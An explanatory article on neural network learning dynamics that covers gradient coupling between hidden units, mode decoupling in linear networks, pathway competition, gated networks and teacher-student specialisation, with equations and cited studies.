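# How hidden units specialise into groups during training, and when the groups learn independently

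## Hidden units, their gradients and what decoupling means

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed function to it. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Training adjusts both sets of weights in small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples.

In many small networks, the hidden units form groups during training, and each group handles a different component of the task, such as one class of inputs or one term of a formula. In some of these networks, each group provably learns its component as if the other groups did not exist. In others, the groups form because the units affect one another while they learn. The presence of groups therefore doesn't show that they learned independently. That depends on the gradient, which determines how each unit's weights change.

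### The gradient on a single unit

Write the network as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,s(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $w_i$ holds the input weights of unit $i$, $a_i$ is its output weight and $s$ is the activation function. A common choice for $s$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Stack the vectors $w_i$ into a matrix, and row $i$ contains every connection that runs from the input into unit $i$, and no others. A hidden unit is this row together with $a_i$. (Most papers say "neuron" for the same thing.)

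The usual measure of error is the squared loss, $L=\tfrac12 E[(y-f(x))^2]$, where $y$ is the target and $E$ averages over inputs. The difference $r(x)=y(x)-f(x)$ is the residual, the part of the target that the network does not yet produce. Gradient descent moves every weight in small steps down the slope of the loss. Theorists often study the limit of infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, because it turns a long list of updates into a differential equation. The derivative of $f(x)$ with respect to $w_i$ is $a_i\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,x$, so the chain rule gives

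$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=a_i\,E[r(x)\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,x],\qquad \frac{da_i}{dt}=E[r(x)\,s(w_i\cdot x)].$$

The other units appear in these equations only inside $r$. In the words of Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, units in such a network "only interact during training through the residual". Writing out the residual makes the interaction visible:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\underbrace{a_iE[y\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,x]}_{\text{pull of the target}}-\underbrace{a_i^2E[s(w_i\cdot x)\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,x]}_{\text{the unit's own output}}-\underbrace{a_i\sum_{j\neq i}a_jE[s(w_j\cdot x)\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,x]}_{\text{interaction term}}$$

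Suppose units $i$ and $j$ are ReLU units with output weights of the same sign, and both are active on the same inputs. Unit $j$ already supplies some output there, and the interaction term pushes $w_i$ away from those inputs. If the output weights have opposite signs, it pushes $w_i$ towards them. The output weight obeys an equation of the same shape:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=E[y\,s(w_i\cdot x)]-a_iE[s(w_i\cdot x)^2]-\sum_{j\neq i}a_jE[s(w_j\cdot x)\,s(w_i\cdot x)].$$

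Both interaction terms come from expanding the loss. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, do this expansion and treat the units as particles. Apart from a constant, the loss is a sum of one-unit terms, which measure how well each unit matches the target, and pair terms. In the notation above, each pair contributes $a_ia_j\,k(w_i,w_j)$, where $k(w_i,w_j)=E[s(w_i\cdot x)\,s(w_j\cdot x)]$ measures how much the two units fire together. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, split the loss in the same way.

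The gradient for the output weight $a_i$ depends on $k$ itself, while the gradient for the input weights $w_i$ depends on the slope of $k$. The slope can be nonzero even where $k$ is zero. For example, if the units are linear, $s(z)=z$, and the input coordinates are uncorrelated with unit variance, then $k=w_i\cdot w_j$, and its slope with respect to $w_i$ is $w_j$. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are perpendicular, the two units' activities are uncorrelated, but each unit still affects the gradient for the other's input weights.

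The word "independent" has another meaning in the particle picture. In a very wide network whose output is an average over units, any single unit has almost no effect on any other, so *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes the units as "particles evolving independently one from each other". Each unit's motion depends on its own weights and on the average distribution of all the weights, and the units interact through that average. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same limit as particles that interact only through the function the network represents. A large group of units can still strongly affect another group in this limit, so independence in this sense does not mean the groups are decoupled.

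### Several outputs, and cross-entropy

When the network has several outputs, each $a_i$ becomes a vector with one entry per output, and so does the residual. The product $a_ia_j$ in the interaction term on $w_i$ turns into a dot product:

$$-\sum_{j\neq i}(a_i\cdot a_j)\,E[s(w_j\cdot x)\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,x].$$

If two units write to perpendicular output directions, such as two different output coordinates, the dot product of their output vectors is zero and neither unit affects the other's input weights. Two units that respond to the same inputs still affect each other's output weights, because the interaction term on the output vector $a_i$ is $-\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\,k(w_i,w_j)$, which contains no dot product between output vectors. Unit $i$ will usually begin to write to unit $j$'s output as well, as long as any residual there correlates with unit $i$'s activity. Perpendicular outputs therefore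 give lasting independence only if the output weights are fixed or the units' activities stay uncorrelated.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss. The network's $K$ outputs go through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum to produce class probabilities $p(x)$. The gradient keeps its form, with $y-p(x)$ in place of the residual:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=E[(a_i\cdot(y-p(x)))\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,x].$$

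This no longer separates into a sum over pairs, because the units interact through the softmax and $p$ is not a sum of contributions from single units. Perpendicular outputs no longer help even partially, since a unit that raises the score of one class lowers the probability of every other class. But near the start of training from tiny weights, every output is close to zero and every class has probability close to $1/K$ whatever the weights are, so the interaction is negligible under cross-entropy as well.

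### When the interaction vanishes

Some conditions remove the interaction between groups for an entire run, and others only for a while.

The clearest case of lasting decoupling is two groups that are never active on the same inputs. For ReLU units, $s(w_j\cdot x)$ is then zero wherever $s(w_i\cdot x)$ or its slope is nonzero, so both interaction terms are exactly zero. This holds for any loss, because only group A's units contribute to the output on inputs that activate group A.

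Weights change during training, so groups of units that start out active on separate inputs may not stay separate. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that they do under strong assumptions. The proof assumes two classes, where inputs from the same class have positive dot products and inputs from different classes have dot products of zero or less. It also assumes that every unit starts out active on one class only, with an output weight whose sign favours that class. An update on an example then adds a positive multiple of that example to the input weights of the units active on it. This makes those units more active on their own class and no more active on the other, so the groups stay separate throughout training. These assumptions mean that the first layer already separates the classes before training begins. Units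 within a group still interact, because they share the same inputs and residual.

A designer can impose the separation instead. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies linear networks with gates that switch units or connections on and off for each input. The gate settings are given as part of the data and do not change during training. Two pathways that end at the same output interact through the correlation between their gated inputs, which is zero if the gates never open both pathways for the same input. In one example, the network routes signals from several input domains to several output domains, one pair at a time, and the correlation between different pathways is zero. The pathways still do not learn independently, because they all share one matrix in the middle of the network, and training any pathway changes that matrix.

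Small initialisation is the most widely used temporary condition. Suppose the network has ReLU units and all its starting weights are of size $\epsilon$. The pull of the target on $w_i$ contains one small factor, $a_i$, so it is of order $\epsilon$. Each piece of the interaction term contains $a_i$, $a_j$ and $w_j$, so it is of order $\epsilon^3$. With weights near 0.01, another unit's influence is about one ten-thousandth of the target's. A wide network has many other units, so their combined output has to be small, not just each unit's.

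*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) draws on earlier work showing that the weights stay small for a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so reducing the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles this time. During this period, the direction of each unit's input weights follows an equation in which the other units appear only in an error term of order $\epsilon$. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has a similar lemma for networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, with units "almost fully decoupled" in the initial stage.

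Not all units leave this state at the same time. Kunin and colleagues divide them into dormant units, whose output is still negligible, and active units, whose output is not. Dormant units don't affect the residual, so they don't influence other units and they evolve independently of each other. Their gradients still depend on the active units through the residual, so each dormant unit can be treated separately only because the active units have settled and the residual is constant. Once a dormant unit becomes active, all the active units adjust jointly to the new residual.

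Suppose the target is a sum of components and group B has finished learning, so that it produces its component exactly. Group B's interaction term then cancels that component's share of the target's pull on group A, so group A's gradient is what it would be if the component had never been part of the task. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) uses this cancellation, along with small initialisation, to show that a network can learn many components almost independently. The paper states explicitly that this independence can't be assumed, since a unit may be drawn to several components at once and units interact through the squared loss. The cancellation also helps to keep units specialised, because it stops units that learn later from growing towards a component that another unit has already fitted.

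The same work gives an example of units that respond to uncorrelated features. Its inputs are random Gaussian vectors and its activation is an even function with no low-order terms. The pair term between two units then depends on the fourth and higher powers of the cosine of the angle between their input weights. In $d$ dimensions, two random directions have a squared cosine of about $1/d$, so the fourth power is about $1/d^2$. When two units are perpendicular, both the pair term and its slope are zero, unlike for the linear units above. The pair term stays small only while the units remain nearly perpendicular, which Ren and colleagues must prove for the trajectory they study. If two units moved toward the same component, their pair term would grow.

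Another way to get an equation in which the units look independent is to assume away their interaction. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, freeze the output weights and assume that the network makes equal progress on all its inputs, which is reasonable for their symmetrical tasks. The errors then keep fixed proportions and change only in overall size, so the direction of a unit's update depends only on its own weights. The overall size of the error still depends on the whole network, so the units share a common speed.

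### Three claims that need different tests

"The units split into independent modules" can mean at least three things: the units specialise, the groups are functionally separable, or the groups are decoupled during training. A network can satisfy one of these without the others.

A hidden unit specialises when its weights come to align with one component of the task, which is tested by comparing each unit with every component. When a second "teacher" network generates the target, the components are the teacher's units. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* treats a student unit as specialised if it overlaps more with exactly one teacher unit than with the rest. During the long plateau in such training, however, *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) finds that all student units overlap about equally with all teacher units.

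If the components have no known direction in weight space, specialisation can be measured from the units' activity instead of their weights. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) does this for a recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) that must hold two bits in memory. It plots how strongly each unit's activity correlates with each of the two outputs. When training included an objective that minimises mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, the units formed two clusters, one per bit. Without that objective, most units responded to both bits, so a task with two separate parts does not guarantee specialised units.

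Functional separability concerns the trained network's behaviour. To test for it, we delete one group and measure the loss on each component separately. Only the loss on the deleted group's own component should rise. Specialised groups can fail this test. For example, a unit aligned with component A might also fire weakly on inputs that belong to component B, and B's units might have learned to cancel the effect. Deleting the A unit would then make performance on B worse, because B's units would still be correcting for an effect that is no longer there.

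Decoupling concerns training itself, so deleting units from the final network cannot establish it. The direct test is to stop at some point during training, change the weights of one group, and recompute the gradient on another. For small changes there is a formula. With squared loss and one output, the sensitivity of unit $i$'s input-weight gradient to unit $j$'s input weights is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}=a_ia_j\,E[s'(w_i\cdot x)\,s'(w_j\cdot x)\,x\,x^{\top}].$$

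This is a block of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the blocks that involve output weights need the same check. If the blocks between two groups stay near zero throughout training, the groups are decoupled in the strict sense. A group that has finished learning often fails this test, because its output weights are large and any change to it would alter the residual. The other groups appear independent of it only while its weights stay fixed. A better experiment for such a group is to remove it together with its component of the target, continue training, and see whether the remaining groups follow the same course as before.

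Decoupled units need not specialise, either. Alleman and colleagues applied their one-unit equation to a task with four clusters of inputs and two labels, with two clusters per label. With the S-shaped tanh activation, all the units turned towards the axis that separates the two labels. With ReLU, some units did the same, while others came to distinguish between clusters that share a label. The update rule ignored the other units in both cases, and the difference came from the activation. A ReLU unit gets no gradient from inputs that leave it inactive, so it tends to strengthen whatever preference it started with.

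### Why units must start out different

A unit must start with some preference that training can strengthen. Two units that start with the same input weights and the same output weight have identical gradients, so they change identically and remain copies throughout training. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* under gradient flow for any continuously differentiable loss that stays the same when two units swap places. If the input weights match but the output weights differ, the factor $a_i$ in the gradient normally makes the units diverge at once.

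A hidden layer made entirely of copies behaves like a single unit, however wide it is. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that training on random batches of examples does not make the copies differ, since they all receive the same batch. Dropout does, because it switches off randomly chosen units during training. If all the weights start at zero and $s(0)=0$, every gradient is zero and the weights don't change at all. The simplest remedy, which *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes, is to draw every starting weight independently at random. Small initialisation does this at a small scale, so the output is negligible but every unit has its own direction.

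Those accidental differences can determine which group each unit joins. In the analysis by Ren and colleagues, the first pairing is between the unit and component whose initial overlap, weighted by the component's strength, is largest.

Şimşek and colleagues also prove a converse, that under gradient flow, units that start out different never become identical in finite time, although they may approach each other in the limit. Noise can change this. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) trained a network of two initially different hidden units by gradient descent, adding fresh random noise to the labels at each step, and the units became copies of each other. Higher learning rates sped up this collapse, up to a threshold above which it no longer happened.

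## Linear networks: independent modes and competing pathways

In a linear network, each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, with no activation function. The network's output is a linear function of its input however many layers it has, so extra layers don't let it represent anything new. Training is still nonlinear, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers, but it is simple enough to solve exactly. In the solution, the task splits into components that the network learns independently of one another. These components usually don't correspond to groups of hidden units.

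### One equation per mode

Let $W$ hold the input weights, with one row per hidden unit, and let $A$ hold the output weights, with one column per hidden unit. For linear units, the gradient equations of the previous section become

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=A^{\top}(C-AW\Sigma),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}=(C-AW\Sigma)W^{\top},$$

where $C=E[yx^{\top}]$ contains the correlations between outputs and inputs, and $\Sigma=E[xx^{\top}]$ contains the correlations among the inputs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations for uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, which makes $\Sigma$ the identity matrix.

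Their method describes the weights by mode instead of by unit. The singular value decomposition writes $C$ as a sum $\sum_\alpha s_\alpha q_\alpha p_\alpha^{\top}$, where the input patterns $p_\alpha$ are perpendicular to each other and so are the output patterns $q_\alpha$. Each pair is a mode, and its singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how strongly the input pattern predicts the output pattern. Now define $b_\alpha=Wp_\alpha$, which lists how strongly each hidden unit responds to input pattern $\alpha$, and $c_\alpha=A^{\top}q_\alpha$, which lists how strongly each unit writes to output pattern $\alpha$. Substituting these into the gradient equations gives

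$$\frac{db_\alpha}{dt}=(s_\alpha-b_\alpha\cdot c_\alpha)\,c_\alpha-\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}(b_\alpha\cdot c_\gamma)\,c_\gamma,$$

and the same equation with $b$ and $c$ swapped. The first term strengthens the mode until $b_\alpha\cdot c_\alpha$ equals $s_\alpha$. The sum is interference from the other modes, and it vanishes if different modes use perpendicular directions in the space of hidden units.

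Suppose, then, that the starting weights are aligned: $b_\alpha$ and $c_\alpha$ both point along a unit vector $r_\alpha$, and these vectors are perpendicular for different modes. The directions never change, and each mode reduces to two numbers, its input strength $b$ and its output strength $c$:

$$\frac{db}{dt}=c\,(s-bc),\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=b\,(s-bc).$$

The squares $b^2$ and $c^2$ change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If the weights also start balanced, with $b=c$, they remain balanced. The mode's overall strength $u=bc$ then obeys

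$$\frac{du}{dt}=(b^2+c^2)(s-u)=2u(s-u).$$

No other mode appears in this equation. Its solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at $t=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$, where $u_0$ is the starting strength. An unbalanced start changes the shape of the curve but leaves the modes independent.

In an example task with two inputs and two outputs, the first output should be three times the first input and the second output should equal the second input. The singular values are 3 and 1. If both modes start at $u=0.001$, the stronger one reaches half strength at $t=\ln(2999)/6=1.33$ and the weaker one at $t=\ln(999)/2=3.45$. At $t=2.1$, the stronger mode is 99% complete and the weaker one is 6% complete. The loss therefore falls in two steps, and smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau between them. If both modes start at $u=10^{-6}$ instead, the half-strength times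 are 2.49 and 6.91.

The second mode would follow exactly the same curve if the first did not exist, so learning modes in sequence is not evidence that they interact. Nor is the order evidence of interaction in networks that learn frequent skills before rare ones.

Random starting weights are not exactly aligned, but if they are small, interference between modes is negligible at first, as it is between units. Each mode therefore begins by growing along its own random direction. In a layer of $n$ units, two random directions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt n$, so a wide layer is already close to aligned. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights and found that the exact curves described learning reasonably well, although interference delayed it. A tanh network behaved similarly on the same task, but they warned that this probably depends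 on the problem.

In a narrow layer the random directions overlap more, and the interference terms push them apart until they are perpendicular. The modes therefore end up independent partly because they interacted earlier. If there are fewer hidden units than modes, the directions can't all become perpendicular, and the network keeps only the strongest modes. In the example, a network with a single hidden unit would learn only the mode of strength 3, although it would easily have learned the other mode if that were the only one.

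### Correlated inputs

Now give the two inputs in the example a correlation $\rho$ and keep the task the same. Start with unit 1 connecting the first input to the first output, through weights $b_1$ and $c_1$, and unit 2 connecting the second input to the second output, through $b_2$ and $c_2$. All the other weights are zero, but their gradients are not. Two of the four cross terms are

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,a_{2\to1}=\rho\,(3-u_1)\,b_2,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,a_{1\to2}=\rho\,(1-u_2)\,b_1,$$

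where $a_{2\to1}$ is the weight from unit 2 to the first output and $a_{1\to2}$ is the weight from unit 1 to the second. The other two, on the input weights, are $\rho(3-u_1)c_1$ and $\rho(1-u_2)c_2$.

The second input now carries some information about the first, so unit 2 can reduce the error on the first output. The gradient for doing so depends on how much unit 1 has already learned. With $\rho=0.5$ and tiny weights, unit 2's connection to the first output initially grows at a rate of $1.5\,b_2$, faster than its connection to its own output, which grows at $1.0\,b_2$.

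The modes remain independent and exactly solvable if the input patterns $p_\alpha$ are uncorrelated with each other in the data, even when the individual inputs are correlated. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) states this condition and notes that theorists have paid little attention to learning with correlated inputs. Under this condition, the equation becomes $du/dt=2u(s-du)$, where $d$ is the variance of the inputs along the mode's pattern. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) uses a solution of this kind, whose timing depends on both $s$ and $d$.

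In the example, the condition fails for any nonzero correlation because the two strengths differ. The condition would hold if both strengths were 1, but the modes would then be the sum and the difference of the two inputs. With $\rho=0.5$ and a starting value of 0.001, the sum reaches half strength at $t=2.30$ and the difference at $t=6.91$. Each of these modes involves both outputs, so the parts that learn independently are no longer the two parts we used to describe the task.

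Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found that the condition held approximately on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

### Modes are not groups of units

Nothing so far determines which hidden units carry a mode. The vectors $r_\alpha$ must be perpendicular, but they can otherwise point anywhere. In the earlier example with uncorrelated inputs and strengths of 3 and 1, two hidden units can carry the modes in different ways. If $r_1=(1,0)$ and $r_2=(0,1)$, each unit carries one mode. If $r_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $r_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the two units share each mode equally. The strength $u_1$ follows the same curve in both networks, as do $u_2$ and the loss.

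In the second network, the modes are decoupled during training but the units are not. The interaction term on one unit's input weights is proportional to the dot product of the two output vectors, which equals $(u_1-u_2)/2$. This dot product is zero at the start and about 1.45 at $t=2.1$. The units are also not functionally separable after training, because deleting one halves the response of each output to its own input and makes each output respond to the wrong input as well.

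Even in the first network, the units learn independently only along the aligned path. Making unit 1's weights larger doesn't affect unit 2's gradient, but tilting unit 1's output vector even slightly towards the second output does.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom there is in general. Any invertible mixing of the hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged if the output weights undo it. This allows almost arbitrary hidden activity, and for one task they chose a perfect solution whose activity patterns formed the shape of an elephant. Requiring the smallest possible weights removes most of this freedom and fixes how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs. The hidden layer can still be rotated arbitrarily, so even a solution with the smallest weights doesn't assign modes to units.

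We can therefore look for separate functions in a hidden layer without assuming that they occupy separate units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) does this by searching for a transformation that sorts the layer's activity into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. If reordering the units is enough to produce these blocks, the units already form groups. If producing them takes a rotation, the functions are separate but each is spread across many units.

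An activation function such as ReLU applies to each unit separately, so rotating the layer would change what the network computes. Individual units therefore matter in a way they don't in a linear network. Dividing the units into groups before training is another way to distinguish them.

### Pathways that compete for a mode

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, studied linear networks with several parallel pathways, each a chain of layers. Every pathway receives the same input, and the network adds up their outputs. The division of units into pathways is fixed, and training determines whether each mode ends up in one pathway or in several.

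For wide networks with random starting weights, they showed that the modes again become independent of one another. The pathways do not, because all of them contribute to the same mode and share its residual. The effect of depth is easiest to see if the layers within each pathway start balanced. Let pathway $a$ have $D$ weight matrices and carry an amount $k_a$ of a mode with singular value $s$. Then

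$$\frac{dk_a}{dt}=D\,k_a^{\,2-2/D}\Big(s-\sum_b k_b\Big).$$

The bracket is the same for every pathway, so any difference in growth comes from the factor in front. With $D=2$ (one hidden layer), that factor is proportional to $k_a$, so the pathways keep their starting proportions. With larger $D$, it rises faster than $k_a$, so it magnifies any lead. Suppose $s=3$ and two pathways start at 0.0011 and 0.001. The 10% advantage produces a final split of about 52 to 48 at $D=2$, 74 to 26 at $D=3$ and 99 to 1 at $D=7$.

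Shi and colleagues found the same trend in simulations of two pathways with layers of 1,000 units, trained on a task with eight inputs and 15 outputs. At depth 2 the pathways shared the modes more or less evenly. At depths 3 and 4 they already shared them unevenly, and by depth 7 each of the strongest modes was mainly in one pathway. The pathway that held a given mode varied with the random starting weights. Networks with ReLU or tanh units followed the same trend. In the limit of infinite width, the starting differences between the pathways disappear and they share every mode equally at any depth.

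These pathways specialise because they interact. The leading pathway shrinks the residual, which removes the other pathway's gradient. Without the leading pathway, the other would learn the whole mode. The result doesn't imply that the pathways divide the modes between them, because two modes can easily end up in the same pathway. At depth 2, a "pathway" is an arbitrary subset of one hidden layer, so the even sharing there is consistent with modes spreading over many units.

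The analysis assumes infinitely small training steps, and larger steps can reverse its conclusion. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the sharpness of each solution, meaning the maximum curvature of the loss there. Gradient descent can't settle where the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size. For two pathways of depth 20 and a mode of strength 1, their formula gives a sharpness of 20 if one pathway carries the mode and about 10.7 if the pathways share it equally. With steps larger than 0.1, one pathway still pulls ahead at first. The error then oscillates, which moves strength to the other pathway until the solution is flat enough to be stable. Kim and Lee saw the same reversal in a small tanh network. At depth 2, meaning a single hidden layer, the two solutions are equally sharp, so this effect doesn't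 rebalance the pathways.

### Networks with gates

Each pathway in the gated linear networks of *The Neural Race Reduction* is linear, but the networks can compute nonlinear functions because different inputs open different pathways. Saxe and colleagues derived mode equations for these networks. One of their tests was XOR, where the network must report whether two binary inputs differ. They gave each of the four input combinations its own pathway. No two pathways are open together, so each learns its example independently. The network's loss curve closely matched that of an ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden units, whose input weights had also formed four types.

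This division breaks down when a task lets pathways share work. A weight matrix that belongs to more pathways receives more gradient terms and grows faster. In the routing task from the previous section, Saxe and colleagues found that the network learned faster when the routes shared more structure. In a network with both shared and dedicated pathways, the shared ones reduce the residual first and dominate. They did so reliably once training covered about 40% of the possible routes, and the network could then handle routes it had never seen. With large initial weights, the shared pathways did not dominate, and the network formed a distinct representation for each input domain.

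That work assumes the gate settings, whereas a ReLU network has to learn its own. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for gated networks that reproduce the training of a given ReLU network. They first added a third input to XOR that makes the classes linearly separable by a margin of $2\Delta$. A gated network can then use two pathways, one per class, or four, one per example. The ReLU network behaved like whichever version learned faster, which was the two-pathway network when $\Delta$ was above $\sqrt{2/3}$ (about 0.82) and the four-pathway network when it was below, even though two pathways would still have been enough.

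In Jarvis and colleagues' main task, the network must output an object's properties in one of three contexts. Some properties are the same in every context and others apply in only one. They found no group of units dedicated to a single context. The matching gated network had one pathway that was always open and three more that were each open in two of the three contexts. With four or five contexts, each context pathway was open in all contexts but one. Every pathway contributed to all the outputs, including outputs that were wrong for the current context, and the other pathways learned to cancel the errors. The paper describes these representations as "not strictly modular or disentangled" but still highly structured. The network does contain groups, but they are neither functionally separable nor decoupled.

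The paper explains this by differences in learning speed. Removing inputs or outputs from a pathway can only lower the largest singular value it learns from, so a more specialised pathway starts learning more slowly. The paper presents the matching network as provably unique, although the last step of the proof compares the two remaining candidates by simulation. One can always copy a ReLU network by giving every unit its own gate, so the comparison is informative only when a few pathways are enough to match it.

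*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) trains the gates together with the weights. The network computes $\sum_p g_pW_px$, where each gate $g_p$ is a single number that scales the weight matrix $W_p$. Two tasks alternate in blocks, and the network receives no signal for which one is current. Training ended in one of two regimes. In the "forgetful" regime, both matrices changed to fit the current task, so the network forgot the previous task at every switch. In the "flexible" regime, each matrix came to fit one task, and the network switched tasks by changing the gates.

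To reach the flexible regime, the gates had to learn faster than the weights, and a penalty had to keep them nonnegative and their total size near one. The penalty doesn't reward specialisation, since two half-open gates satisfy it perfectly well. What drives the matrices apart is feedback between the weights and the gates. Write $\bar w$ for how differently the two matrices represent the tasks, $\bar g$ for the difference between the gates, and $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2$ for the errors along the two tasks. Up to constants that set the speeds, and with the matrices equally specialised,

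$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt}\propto\bar g\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2),\qquad \frac{d\bar g}{dt}\propto\bar w\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2).$$

A small difference between the matrices makes the gates separate, which directs the next updates mostly to one matrix. Longer blocks strengthened specialisation even when total training time stayed the same.

Fast gates also preserve what the matrices have learned. For fully specialised matrices, an exact solution gives the specialisation when the gates cross as $\bar w=\sqrt{1-\tau_g/2\tau_w}$, where $\tau_g$ and $\tau_w$ are the time constants of the gates and the weights. Specialisation falls temporarily from 1 to 0.71 if the two time constants are equal, but only to 0.99 at the values in the main simulation, $\tau_g=0.03$ and $\tau_w=1.3$. The two matrices first specialise by interacting, then learn almost independently once the gates have separated,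 because a closed gate removes its matrix from the output and blocks that matrix's gradient.

Sandbrink and colleagues then removed the built-in pathways and trained an ordinary linear network with one hidden layer. They gave the output weights a faster learning rate and a penalty, and sorted the hidden units by which task their input weights matched best. The units formed two groups, and the output weights switched between them as the gates had done. Without the penalty, the same network stayed in the forgetful regime.

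## Student networks that copy a teacher's units

In a linear network, a component of the task need not correspond to a single hidden unit. To find out whether nonlinear units learn individual components, theorists train one network, called the student, on random inputs labelled by a fixed network, called the teacher. The teacher's hidden units are the components of the task. Because we know these units, we can measure at any point in training which of them each student unit resembles.

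### Tracking the overlaps

The student computes $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,s(w_i\cdot x)$ as before. Let the teacher compute $y(x)=\sum_m a^*_m\,s(v_m\cdot x)$, where $v_m$ holds the input weights of teacher unit $m$. Three matrices of dot products describe how the units relate to each other:

$$R_{im}=w_i\cdot v_m,\qquad Q_{ij}=w_i\cdot w_j,\qquad T_{mn}=v_m\cdot v_n.$$

Row $i$ of $R$ lists how far student unit $i$ points along each teacher unit, so a specialised student has one large entry per row. $Q$ compares the student units with one another, and $T$ compares the teacher units with one another. $T$ stays fixed during training.

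Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussians with unit variance. Then the weighted sums $w_i\cdot x$ and $v_m\cdot x$ are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the entries of $Q$, $R$ and $T$. The loss is an average over these sums, so it depends on the input weights only through these three matrices.

The overlaps also determine their own rate of change. Let the student see each example once and take a step of size $\eta/N$ on it, where $N$ is the number of inputs, and let time $t$ be the number of examples seen divided by $N$. Taking the dot product of unit $i$'s update with $v_m$ and averaging over examples gives

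$$\frac{dR_{im}}{dt}=\eta\,a_i\Big(\sum_n a^*_n E[s(v_n\cdot x)\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,(v_m\cdot x)]-\sum_j a_j E[s(w_j\cdot x)\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,(v_m\cdot x)]\Big).$$

Each average involves at most three of the Gaussian sums, so the three matrices are enough to evaluate it. The equation for $Q$ has the same structure, plus a term in $\eta^2$ for the noise of training on single examples. With a similar equation for the output weights, the system is closed, meaning that the current overlaps and output weights determine all the later ones. The equations become exact as $N$ grows. For two student units, two teacher units and 10,000 inputs, nine changing numbers replace 20,002 weights. The interaction term remains, as the part of the second sum with $j\neq i$.

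Two pairs of physicists developed this method in 1995, Biehl and Schwarze in *Learning by on-line gradient descent* and Saad and Solla in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. Saad and Solla's paper gave an analytic solution for general two-layer networks, which they used to study the effect of the learning rate. They also applied the method to "soft committee machines", in which all the output weights are equal and fixed, and found that each student unit comes to align with a particular teacher unit.

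### The symmetric plateau

Before that happens, the student units typically spend a long time looking alike. The reason is easiest to see for a smooth activation and small starting weights. The slope $s'(w_i\cdot x)$ is then close to $s'(0)$ for every input, so the pull of the target on $w_i$ is roughly $a_i\,s'(0)\,E[yx]$. For Gaussian inputs,

$$E[yx]=\sum_m a^*_m\,E[s'(v_m\cdot x)]\,v_m,$$

which is a weighted sum of the teacher's vectors and is the same for every student unit. All the student units therefore turn towards or away from one common direction, depending on the signs of their output weights. If the teacher's vectors are perpendicular, with equal lengths and equal output weights, this direction overlaps equally with all of them.

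The student has now learned what the teacher's units have in common, and the loss levels off. The student's units are nearly identical. If they were exactly identical, they would receive identical gradients and stay that way. This symmetric state is an unstable fixed point of the equations, so the small differences left over from the random initialisation grow until the units separate.

Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, observed this sequence with more realistic inputs than independent Gaussian numbers. Their "hidden manifold" model draws a set of latent numbers, mixes them into a longer list of inputs and applies a nonlinear function to each input. The teacher receives the latent numbers and the student receives the inputs. The student's weight vectors therefore have more entries than the teacher's, so $R$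 here is the covariance between the weighted sums of a student unit and a teacher unit. In the limit of many inputs, these sums are still jointly Gaussian if the student's weights don't line up too closely with the mixing matrix, so the method still works.

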